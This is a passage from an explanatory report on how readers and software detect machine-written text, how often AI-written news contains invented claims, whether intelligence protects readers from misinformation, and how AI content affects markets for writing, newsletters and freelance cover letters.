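Some signs now mean opposite things for different models. Pew counts the Oxford comma as typical of AI, but the models that Desai and colleagues tested linked a missing Oxford comma to news articles by OpenAI's GPT models. They linked spaces around dashes to Claude, and stock clichés and invented quotations to Gemini. Readers would have to keep relearning these signs as companies release new models.

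Writers who try to hide a model's involvement don't always succeed. Joos and colleagues found that more detailed instructions made a model's changes easier to notice, even when they included an instruction not to sound like AI.

### Who gets accused

In May 2026 a writer whose story had appeared in the magazine *Granta* faced accusations of using AI. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. According to Desai and colleagues, the writer was innocent of misconduct and went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

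People writing in a second language once had particular reason to worry about AI detectors. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) warned that detectors might wrongly flag people with certain language backgrounds more often than others. The following year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as machine-written.

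The best current software probably no longer makes this mistake nearly as often. The human-written texts that Gemini judged included student essays, peer reviews and academic writing, some of it presumably by non-native speakers. If non-native speakers had written just 1% of the 9,687 texts and the old error rate still applied, there would have been about 50 false alarms instead of one. But the researchers didn't report their results separately, so a smaller bias could remain. People who use old or free detectors can't assume the problem has shrunk. The detector that He and Govindan used labelled a site hosting the Bible as machine-written, because detectors tend to mistake text that was common in their training data for a model's output.

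Readers also accuse books of being machine-written without using detection software. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon, and 36 of them made this accusation. It appeared in over a third of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, compared with about 6% for gardening and less than 1% for American history. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reader wrote that most of the book was "either AI generated" or something similarly worthless, and another compared it to text copied from ChatGPT.

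Seven of the 36 accusations gave no evidence. Most of the others cited shallow content, poor writing or a style the reader associated with language models. A few gave more concrete evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide said that its author didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants, which is good reason to distrust the book even if a person wrote it. Six accusations concerned guides to computer security exams, which sound formulaic because they follow a published syllabus.

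Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" has become a general insult for formulaic writing. If so, the texts readers flag may well be worse than average, even though readers can't tell who wrote them, because poor quality makes them suspicious. The formula above excludes this possibility by assuming that flags depend only on authorship. But then the useful signal comes from the reader's judgment of the content, and guessing about the author adds only the risk of a false accusation. Suspicion can also mislead, as when people in the health study described earlier suspected accurate text more often than pseudoscience.

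### Does machine-written text contain more errors?

The clearest evidence that recognizing machine-written text would help readers comes from newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They then checked 100 articles labelled machine-written and 100 labelled human for hallucinations (details made up by a model), and found them in 41% of the machine-labelled articles and 5% of the others.

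That gap is large, and occasional detector errors would tend to shrink it by mixing the two groups. But the groups differed in other ways. Machine-written articles were more common in small local papers and on subjects such as the weather and technology. Papers with few staff may make more mistakes whether or not they use AI. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the 41% may be too high for articles written today.

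Dolezal and colleagues looked for a similar problem across the web and didn't find one. They sampled websites from each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025 and had a model pick up to five factual claims from each site. Fifty people looked up the claims. Months with more machine-written text did not tend to have more refuted claims. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance.

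This test would probably have detected only a large effect. Each of the fifty people checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, and an error rate based on so few articles varies a lot by chance. The researchers also compared months with one another, not machine-written pages with human ones. Their result is a reason to doubt that the web filled up with falsehoods during those years, but the newspaper comparison is better evidence on whether a given machine-written article is likely to contain a falsehood.

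Models make fewer serious mistakes when they have a text to work from. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by the assistants in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The original article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

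The 2.5% error rate is for sentences and the 41% figure is for whole newspaper articles, so the two can be consistent. If each sentence independently has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, a text of 20 sentences has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Even when nearly every sentence in a machine-written article is correct, a reader can still have a good chance of picking up a false claim.

Readers want more than accuracy. In several of the studies that Ramos reviewed, experts rated machine-written application statements and manuscripts higher than those written by people. But Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written and AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in content than other websites were. Each page might be useful by itself, but after reading one, a reader will learn less from the next.

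### From detection to fewer errors

The newspaper figures can be used to estimate what a filter on authorship would achieve. Suppose that 35% of the articles a reader sees are machine-written, and that 41% of those and 5% of the human-written ones contain an invented claim. Without a filter, about 18% of the articles she reads contain an invented claim.

| Who does the flagging | Flagged articles with an invented claim | Other articles with an invented claim |
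|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 22% | 15% |
| Experienced users of models | 39% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41% | 6% |

A reader who spotted machine-written articles only as accurately as the lecturers did would hardly benefit. She would skip 43% of all articles, and the share with an invented claim among those she still read would fall only from 18% to 15%. Good software could lower it to 6%, so accurate detection would help a lot if the newspaper figures hold elsewhere. But even perfect detection wouldn't lower the share if machine-written articles contained invented claims no more often than human-written ones.

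The software would still discard many sound articles, because 59% of the machine-written ones contained no invented claim. That may be acceptable to someone choosing among forty reports of the same event, but the software identifying a particular article as machine-written is a poor reason to call it false.

### Careless and careful use

Machine authorship may predict errors mainly because it often means that nobody checked the text. Owners of many sites full of machine-written text have little reason to check it, since a site that earns its money from single visits loses little when a visitor leaves disappointed. He and Govindan found that 80% of such sites in their web sample had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. These sites were also less likely to seek returning readers. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the others.

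On one site, every recent guide to car maintenance began with a stray piece of formatting code from the model, which any editor who looked at the page would have deleted. Another group of 32 sites had no advertisements. These sites linked to websites that pay for links to improve their search rankings, so the group's owner could profit even if nobody read the articles.

A nurse who has a model correct her guide to storing insulin, by contrast, knows the subject, has read the text, and will have patients coming back to her if it is wrong. Some detectors would still flag her guide along with the car site. None of these studies compares machine-written text checked by a knowledgeable person with machine-written text that nobody checked, so the claim that her guide is more reliable is an inference.

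Checking matters because readers often won't notice what a model has added. In the LinkedIn experiment, one instruction to the model was to insert an idea that wasn't in the original post. Joos and colleagues found that readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy, although the author had given no basis for the new idea.

Software can now distinguish some of these cases. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who came up with a text's ideas as well as who wrote its sentences. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99% of the texts that combined human ideas with a model's prose. A filter based on ideas would therefore probably let the nurse's guide through and stop most of what a model had thought up by itself. It would also let through a person's mistaken ideas about insulin, because it doesn't detect whether anyone has checked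 them.

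## Does intelligence protect readers from bad shortcuts?

Software can increasingly tell who wrote a text and even who thought of its ideas, but somebody still has to judge whether the ideas are right. Intelligent readers would seem to have an advantage here, and to be harder to mislead with polished prose. The evidence is mixed, partly because people use "intelligence" for several things that don't always go together:

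- general intelligence: the ability to reason and learn that shows up across many kinds of mental test. Psychologists often separate fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary
- reflective thinking: the habit of checking one's first answer before giving it
- education: years of schooling, or the highest qualification
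- knowledge of the topic.

A law professor may have plenty of the first three and still not know whether a guide to storing insulin is correct.

The usual measure of reflective thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that invite a wrong first answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the reader has to work out the price of the ball. Many people think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Since people who are bad at arithmetic may get this wrong however carefully they think, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, added four questions that don't involve calculation.

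### Reflection, age and education

The largest body of evidence comes from *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments. In these, 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether news headlines were true or false, and on average they were right 68% of the time. The researchers then estimated how each trait related to people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination) and their lean towards answering "true" or "false" (response bias).

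| Reader | Difference in discrimination | Difference in lean (minus is towards "false") | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | | | 72% | 28% |
| More reflective | +0.66 | −0.19 | 77% | 13% |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 | 72% | 16% |
| More educated | +0.07 | +0.10 | 77% | 30% |

The last two columns are calculated from the estimates, using a reader with average discrimination (1.19) and no lean as the baseline. They show the direction of the differences better than the size, because the size depends on how far apart two readers are on each trait.

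In the calculation, more reflective people accept slightly more true news than the average reader, even though they leaned towards answering "false". They are better at telling true from false, and this outweighs their caution. A warning that only makes readers more suspicious doesn't improve this ability, so it leads them to reject more true news.

Education had such a small estimated effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones that the effect could be zero. More educated people were slightly more likely to believe both kinds. This fits with the historians who, despite their doctorates, were far worse than fact-checkers at judging unfamiliar websites. However, the estimate compares people with the same reflection score, so if schooling makes people more reflective, the estimate would leave out some of its benefit.

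An Italian survey makes a large hidden benefit from education less likely. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) asked 3,025 people, chosen to match the Italian population, to sort six headlines into real and fake. Even before adjustment for other traits, the correlation between education and the number of right answers was only 0.04. The topic mattered somewhat more, as people got 73% right on the war in Ukraine, 70% on climate change and 67% on vaccinations. The researchers suggest that the last two topics require scientific knowledge that fewer people have, although the war was also much in the news at the time.

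The result for reflection is more robust, but it doesn't prove that reflecting on a headline helps. Sultan and colleagues say it is unclear what the test measures, and it may simply measure effort. Participants recruited through the website MTurk had better discrimination than those recruited through Lucid by 0.60, nearly as much as the estimate for reflection. Someone who clicks through a survey as fast as possible will probably miss both the price of the ball and the clues in the headlines.

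A high reflection score is also a weak guide to how well an individual judges headlines. In a study by Hubeny and colleagues, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines, and the correlation between reflection and skill at telling true headlines from false ones was 0.30. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more reflective of two randomly chosen people would be the better judge about 60% of the time.

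### Reflective people take sides too

People in the pooled experiments were more likely to call a headline true when it favoured their own party, and this tendency was stronger among more reflective people. Psychologists call this pattern motivated reflection. One possible explanation is that people who are good at reasoning use that skill to find reasons to accept claims that suit them and reject those that don't.

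Sultan and colleagues advise caution, because the effect is small (0.16) and some large studies have failed to find it. Their data could also be explained without rationalising. People tend to believe familiar headlines, and they may have seen more of the news that favours their own side. If reflective people also follow the news more closely, that could give them a larger partisan lean. Either way, the lean affected how much evidence reflective people seemed to want from each side, but it didn't reduce their advantage in telling true headlines from false ones.

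To find out what kind of person is prone to such leanings, Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits, including reflection, open-minded thinking, self-esteem, narcissism and intellectual humility. They calculated three scores for each person: discrimination, a general threshold for accepting claims, and myside bias, the difference between the person's thresholds for claims that suit their views and claims that don't. A second study repeated this with 222 people and statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

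In both studies, people who scored higher on reflection and open-minded thinking had better discrimination. None of the 15 traits reliably predicted the acceptance threshold or myside bias in both studies. Samples of this size often miss correlations below about 0.2, so weak links may exist, including the small one that Sultan and colleagues found, but strong links are unlikely.

This matters because, in the political study, the threshold predicted belief in false headlines better than the ability to tell true headlines from false ones did. People accepted 28% of the false headlines but only 46% of the true ones, so many would have known more if they had been less strict. Doing well on reasoning puzzles doesn't show a reader that her own threshold is about right. She could get some idea by noting which headlines she doubted and checking a month later how many turned out to be true, counting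 stories that pleased her separately from stories that annoyed her.

### What headline tests leave out

In almost all the pooled experiments, half the headlines were false, a far higher share than most people see in their daily reading. The researchers also chose what participants read, whereas readers outside the laboratory choose for themselves. People who are good at spotting false headlines don't always choose reliable things to read.

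Older adults are the clearest case. They were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false, yet other research finds that they visit more low-quality news sites and share more misinformation. Suppose a younger reader sees 1,000 headlines, of which 20 are false, and believes 28% of the false ones. An older reader believes only 16%, but 100 of her 1,000 headlines are false. She ends up with 16 false beliefs and the younger reader with about 6. The numbers of false headlines are invented, but they show how a difference in what people read can outweigh a difference in how well they judge it. (The older people in online experiments may also be unusually comfortable with computers, as Sultan and colleagues point out, so the average older reader may judge less well than they did.)

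The tests also ask people whether each headline is true. Someone scrolling through a feed has to think of that question herself, and a person who can reflect when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted. So these experiments only show how well reflective readers can decide what to believe when they try.

### Choosing a shortcut and following it

Psychologists once expected a quick filter to be most useful to people who find careful analysis hard. They reasoned that if weighing many cues takes a lot of mental effort, people with less capacity would rely more on simple rules.

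Bröder and Newell (2008) review their own experiments in *Challenging some common beliefs*. Many used a stock market game in which players repeatedly chose between companies described by yes-or-no facts, such as whether turnover had grown in recent months, and paid for each fact they uncovered. In some versions, buying more facts improved players' choices enough to cover the cost. In others it didn't, and players earned more with take-the-best, the rule of choosing by the most reliable fact on which the companies differ.

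In the first study to include an intelligence test, the people who used take-the-best were slightly more intelligent than those who weighed all the facts. Bröder and his co-author had expected the opposite, but they then worked out that take-the-best happened to earn about 10% more in that version of the game. Two further experiments, which Bröder published in 2003, found the same small difference in other versions where take-the-best earned more. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at noticing that the simple rule earned more, rather than drawn to simplicity for its own sake.

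A later experiment supports this reading. Half the participants had to count how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits while they played. The simple rule had a slight advantage in this game, and 60% of the undistracted players used it, compared with 26% of the distracted ones. The other players in both groups weighed several facts at once. Bröder and Newell conclude that following either kind of rule takes little mental capacity, at least with a handful of facts on a screen, and that the hard part is working out which rule to use.

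However, distraction did push players towards the simple rule when they had to recall the facts from memory. A reader trying to remember what she has heard about two publishers is in a similar position, so a rule with a single cue saves her effort. When she compares two pages in front of her, she is more like a player with the facts on the screen.

The evidence from the stock market game covers only cases where the simple rule was better. Michalkiewicz, Arden and Erdfelder (2017) tested more kinds of case in *Do Smarter People Employ Better Decision Strategies?*, using the recognition heuristic. When people who follow this heuristic recognise only one of two things, they assume it ranks higher and ignore whatever else they know about it.

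| How well the recognition heuristic worked | Who relied on it more |
|---|---|
| It worked well | people with higher general intelligence |
| Using further knowledge worked better | people with lower fluid intelligence |
| Both worked about equally well | no significant link with intelligence |

Crystallised intelligence made no significant difference in the second case, so the ability to deal with a new situation seems to have been what helped. A reader who relies on familiar publishers is using a similar heuristic. By this evidence, an intelligent reader is more likely to rely on familiar names when they are a good guide, and to look further when they aren't.

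She can do this only if she has some way of knowing which situation she is in. Players of the stock market game could learn from their results, but readers get so little feedback that even a clever one may not notice when her rule has stopped working.

Even with feedback, people are slow to change. In another version of the game, the payoffs changed after 80 rounds so that a different rule worked better. Most players kept to the old rule, and a hint that something had changed barely helped. Those who had learned to weigh all the facts were even slower to switch than those who had learned the simple rule. Anyone who learned to judge writing before language models existed is in a similar position, even if they learned to do it carefully.

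### Repetition sways clever people too

People take some shortcuts without choosing to. For example, they are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. Intelligence could strengthen or weaken this tendency. An intelligent person might remember the statement better, which would make it feel more familiar, but might also be reflective enough to ask whether familiarity is a good reason to believe it.

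*Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,196 people. Six studies used trivia, such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", and one used political headlines. Repeating a claim increased belief in it in every study. The researchers also measured intelligence, reflection, reliance on intuition, and the desire for firm answers, but none of these traits consistently made the effect larger or smaller. Ye and colleagues report that the effect persists when researchers pay people to be accurate.

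The difficulty with this result is that a short experiment measures one person's susceptibility to repetition very roughly. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, use a formula for the reliability of such a measurement, which is 1 when it is perfect:

reliability = *γ*² / (*γ*² + 2/*L*).

*L* is the number of repeated statements each person judges, with an equal number of new ones. *γ* is how much people truly differ relative to how much one person's answers vary from statement to statement. In the student samples that Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed, the median *γ* was 0.22. At that value, a test with ten repeated and ten new statements would have a reliability of about 0.19. Unreliable measurement shrinks a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and susceptibility would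 appear as 0.13, even with a perfect intelligence test. Testing more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this shrinkage.

De keersmaecker and colleagues designed each study to detect correlations of 0.20, so some could have missed a real link. Their first study provides the weakest evidence, because students took a test of fluid intelligence and judged the statements five to seven days later. In two studies that Zajdler and Schnuerch examined, *γ* fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 after a week. With *γ* that low, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear close to zero.

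But *γ* fell because people differed less from one another, while their answers were about as erratic as before. So after a week, repetition seems to sway almost everyone to a similar degree, leaving few differences for intelligence to explain. Studies of other traits have produced conflicting results. In some experiments in *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020), repetition had a larger effect on people who enjoy difficult thinking, but only when nobody had warned participants that some statements might be false.

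Knowledge only partly protects readers from believing a claim because it is repeated. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged repeated statements true even though they knew better. In research that Zajdler and Schnuerch describe, older adults were less swayed than younger ones by falsehoods they knew to be false, but equally swayed by unfamiliar ones. Even professional fact-checkers believe a claim more after seeing it twice. Clever or well-informed readers therefore have as much reason as anyone to ask whether a claim is true when they first see it.

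### After a correction

Intelligence may help more once somebody points out a mistake, because the reader then has to work out what the correction changes. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, using a made-up story about an Estonian company that let its staff choose their own hours. Some participants read that the company had lost money because people worked inefficiently late at night. They later read a fact-check saying that this was careless journalism and that the losses came from expired supply contracts.

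In between, participants took a test of fluid intelligence made up of logic puzzles. In one, they were told that the pedal is depressed if the oil drips or the engine whirrs, and that the oil is dripping, and had to conclude that the pedal is depressed. In both experiments, with 355 and 725 people, those who did better on the puzzles changed their opinion of flexible hours more after the correction. Whether people said they enjoyed thinking had no significant effect of its own.

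The advantage was small and lay in how much people changed their opinions. When the researchers looked only at opinions after the correction, they found no sign that fluid intelligence affected how much the false story still influenced people. An older study they cite did find such a difference. Participants read that a young woman had stolen drugs and then learned that this was untrue. Only those with lower scores on a vocabulary test continued to think worse of her.

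Corrections also work only on people who see them. Intelligence can't help a reader benefit from a correction if she has already closed the page, or if she skips the fact-checker's site because it looks machine-written. Publishers should state which earlier claim was wrong and what the true explanation is, so that readers don't have to work it out.

### Are trusting people gullible?

Many people think suspicion is a sign of intelligence. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber asked 46 business students whether a trusting manager or an equally capable but distrustful one should interview applicants at a firm that had a problem with dishonest candidates, and 85% chose the distrustful one. In a Japanese survey reported in *Trust and Social Intelligence*, 66% of students thought that people who believed a proverb recommending distrust were smarter than those who believed one recommending trust.

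In American survey data, however, more intelligent people tend to trust others more. Carl and Billari (2014), in *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States*, used a national survey that asks whether "most people can be trusted" and includes a ten-word vocabulary test, which correlates well with a longer intelligence test. Among people with the same education, income and other characteristics, those who got all ten words right were 34 percentage points more likely to trust others than those who got none right.

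One explanation Carl and Billari consider is that intelligent people are better at judging whom to trust, so others let them down less often. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had a related theory that trusting people learn to recognise warning signs because they deal with more strangers and sometimes get hurt. Distrustful people avoid the harm but also miss the chance to learn. In his group's experiments, people with high general trust paid more attention to signs that someone was untrustworthy and predicted more accurately whether strangers would cooperate in a game.

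Carter and Weber tested the idea directly. They filmed job interviews in which half the candidates told at least three substantial lies, and every candidate stood to earn an extra $20 for being believed. More trusting viewers were better at identifying the liars (a correlation of 0.54) but not reliably better at recognising the honest candidates. Only 29 people watched the videos, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. There were also only eight videos, and other liars might have given different results.

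*Evidence for the modularity of trustworthiness detection in an economic game* (Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that intelligence makes people better at judging whom to trust. In five studies, people played a game in which they could gain by trusting the right strangers, judging them from photographs. They had some ability to tell from a face who would be trustworthy, but more intelligent people were no better at it, and it took no noticeable effort. Most people preferred photographs that also showed hair and clothing, although these made their judgements worse because they began to reason consciously about what they saw.

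Judging a face in a photograph is a different task from judging what someone says in an interview, so these findings don't directly contradict one another. But they make it harder to attribute the link between intelligence and trust to a general talent for spotting cheats. Intelligent people may instead trust others more because they live and work among people who treat them better, in ways that education and income don't fully capture.

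None of this research involved reading, and a reader usually has no voice or real face to judge. Yamagishi's theory also assumes that misplaced trust has painful consequences, as when a business partner disappears with the money. Someone who believes a false article may suffer no harm and so learn nothing from the mistake. His point about distrust applies better to reading, because a reader who refuses every unfamiliar source will never find out which ones she could have relied on.

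### One rule or several?

Readers differ more in their ability to choose a good rule than in their ability to follow one. This is a reason for people who can test rules, such as researchers and teachers, to do much of the choosing and give most readers the same default. Checking who vouches for a text is a good candidate because it doesn't require the reader to understand the subject.

The pooled headline experiments give some support to the idea that seeing a source can help most where people judge the content less well. Showing a headline's source improved people's discrimination between true and false headlines by 0.44 (range 0.15 to 0.74). It helped Republicans more than Democrats, and Republicans had been less accurate on average, perhaps partly because more of the false stories in circulation favour their side. But party is a poor stand-in for ability. Sultan and colleagues also warn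 that people can use AI to fake the signs of a credible source.

The most able readers have the most to gain from making exceptions to the default of judging by the source, such as following the argument on an unknown hydrologist's blog. But they should make exceptions only on subjects they know. Suppose judging by the source is right 80% of the time, while a nurse judging by the text alone is right 95% of the time on insulin and 60% on pension law. She should trust her own reading on insulin and the source on pensions, though she is equally intelligent in both cases. On politics, even a well-informed reader should be wary of exceptions that always favour her own side.

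Some readers may need a shorter rule than the default. Looking up a source means searching the web, and in the experiments on false news articles, people with weaker digital skills tended to get worse search results. Someone who often can't tell a useful result from a useless one might do better with a short list of outlets, chosen with help from a librarian or a trusted relative. She would miss more good work by unknown writers than a skilled searcher would, but she would spend less time on pages she can't judge.

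## What happens when many people filter at once

A rule for deciding what to trust can help each person who uses it and still do harm once it becomes common. A short list of trusted outlets, for example, may be the best rule for a reader with weak search skills. But if ten million people use the same list, good writers who aren't on it lose most of their audience, and a mistake by a listed outlet reaches everyone who uses the list.

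### Four parts of epistemic health

Epistemic health is how well a society's members form true beliefs, reject false ones and know whom to rely on. Researchers can measure parts of it but can't reduce it to a single number.

| Part | A possible measure | A filter that would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of belief | share of claims that people judge correctly | one that rejects much of what is true |
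| Calibration of trust | how much more people trust reliable sources than unreliable ones | one that lowers trust in all sources alike |
| Variety of sources | effective number of sources that people hear | one list that everybody shares |
| Incentives for reliable work | how much more careful producers earn than careless ones | one based on a cue that careless producers can copy |

The effective number of sources is 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each source's share of people's attention. If ten outlets get 10% each, the effective number is 10. If one gets 55% and the other nine get 5% each, it is about 3, although people can still choose among ten.

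A filter can make what people read more accurate while reducing the number of sources they rely on. If everyone read only the most accurate newspaper in the country, their beliefs might become more accurate for a while. But the effective number of sources would fall to 1, and readers would have nowhere to learn of that newspaper's mistakes.

### Will good writers leave or gain readers?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how doubt can destroy a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who stop selling. The average car for sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

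The same could happen to writers. Suppose readers would pay €10 a month for a reliable newsletter and €2 for an unreliable one, but can't tell them apart. If a share *q* of newsletters is reliable, readers will pay 2 + 8*q* euros for any newsletter. Careful writers need €7 from each subscriber to cover their research. With 80 reliable newsletters and 20 unreliable ones, readers pay €8.40 and the careful writers stay. If 30 more unreliable newsletters appear, the price drops to about €6.92 and careful writers start to quit. Each departure lowers the price further, until only unreliable newsletters remain, at €2. This happens even though readers judge the average newsletter correctly.

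Readers may also leave the market. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents an economic model in which the volume of AI content harms readers, as pollution does. A reader's net benefit is what she gains from the quality of her purchase, minus its price and an amount that grows with the volume of AI content. If that amount grows large enough, even people who care a lot about quality and could have bought good work stop buying.

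The opposite prediction is that when people can't judge a text, they will place more value on publishers they already trust. This builds on Akerlof's own point that brand names and guarantees can keep a market going. Investors do something similar when they move money into safe investments during a crisis, which economists call a flight to quality.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, work out when this should happen. Every outlet's reports already contain some error, and AI fakes would otherwise add the same amount, Δ, to each outlet's error. But a careful outlet can catch some of the fakes, so its error grows only by *α*Δ, where *α* is between 0 and 1.

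To see why *α* matters, suppose a careless outlet's error starts at 4 and a careful one's at 1. If fakes add 2 to both, the careless outlet goes from four times as much error to only twice as much (6 against 3), and readers have less reason to pay for the careful one. If the careful outlet catches nine-tenths of the new errors (*α* = 0.1), its error rises only to 1.2, and the careless outlet has five times as much. Readers should then trust the careful outlet slightly less than before, but they have more reason to read it. In this example, the careful outlet gains by this ratio whenever *α* is below a quarter.

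### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante and colleagues tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper with 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a small share of website visitors by pop-up, to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. A randomly chosen half saw three pairs of photographs and had to say which were AI-generated. The other half saw similar photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in.

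People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the other group got 88% right. Those who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in the media also fell across the board, but only by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.02 from about 2.9, and trust in the tabloid Bild and in Instagram fell by 0.05 each. The quiz didn't make people worse at ranking reliable outlets above unreliable ones.

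People who had taken the AI quiz trusted the newspaper less but used it more. Over the next three days, they visited its pages 2.5% more often than the other group. The difference shrank after that, and by the second week the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others.

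These results support the flight to quality, but only for people who had already chosen the newspaper. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not visit more. The quiz also did not change how much people said they were willing to pay. Because it was about pictures and came from the newspaper, it may have reminded people that the newspaper checks what it prints. A stranger's warning about machine-written articles might not have done that. In a February 2026 survey of a different sample, the researchers found no long-term effect on concern or trust. According to the trial registry's entry for *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the team has since run a larger trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, but the entry gives no results.

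People also have to notice a fake before they can react to it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency's photograph or an AI-generated image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed on average between the two groups, and many participants couldn't remember afterwards where the picture had come from.

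Doubt doesn't always lead people to better sources. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who were sceptical of news organisations turned to alternative channels. A subscriber to a good newspaper and a follower of a conspiracy podcast can both respond to doubt by going back to the source they already trust, but only the subscriber's choice makes society's beliefs more accurate.

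The market for novels fits neither prediction neatly. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and Liu (2026) ran a detector on 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched them to sales records. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, although none of them disclosed whether they contained any, so buyers seem to have favoured the other books somewhat. But the number of books that sold grew faster than total revenue, so revenue per selling book fell in most genres. For example, if the number of selling books rose from 100 to 150 while revenue rose from $100,000 to $120,000, average revenue per book would fall from $1,000 to $800. Books without AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread most. Those genres may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that careful writers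 can lose income even when buyers prefer their work.

### How cover letters lost their value

The best evidence of a cue losing its meaning comes from *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026), the study of Freelancer.com cover letters mentioned earlier. People use the site to bid for short jobs such as building a website. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

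The researchers measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing its words with those in the job description, giving more weight to rare words. A letter about the employer's checkout page scores higher than one that only promises hard work. Before the button existed, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average gave the applicant a 17% better chance of getting the job. Using the button raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had written generic letters gained most.

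The 52% drop in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (employers contacting the applicant) appeared within a month of the launch and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs. Meanwhile, the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which is based on past work, rose by 22%.

Applicants used the button for only 17% of the letters, though they may have written others with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. A cue can evidently lose much of its value before most people start faking it. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and that 60% of able applicants and 20% of the others write tailored letters. An employer who receives a tailored letter can be 75% sure that the applicant is able. Now suppose half of those in each group who had sent generic letters start using the button. Then 80% of able applicants and 60% of the others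 send tailored letters, and the employer can be only 57% sure.

In this example, an able applicant who still writes every letter herself is worse off. Tailoring lost value on the real site too, both in letters written with the button and in those written without it. The gain to people who used the button is less certain. Access to it raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, but Cui and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

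They found no change in the total number of people hired or in wages. Employers may still have hired different people, and Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tried to estimate whether they did for coding jobs on the same site. Before language models, employers valued a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored as much as a bid $26 lower, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. When applicants used the button to write their letters, more tailoring went with less effort, and tailoring no longer predicted whether they would finish.

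They then built a model of the market from the older data and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information at all.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| How often they hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to workers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | up by less than 1% |

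Able workers lose because they tend to ask for more money, and without informative letters employers choose mainly on price. Employers get worse workers but pay less, so they end up about as well off as before.

These results come from a simulation, and the researchers inferred ability from bids and effort instead of measuring it. The simulated employers also can't set a short test or arrange a call, as real ones could. But real employers' greater reliance on reputation looks worrying, because one estimate is that reputation and the other features an employer can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

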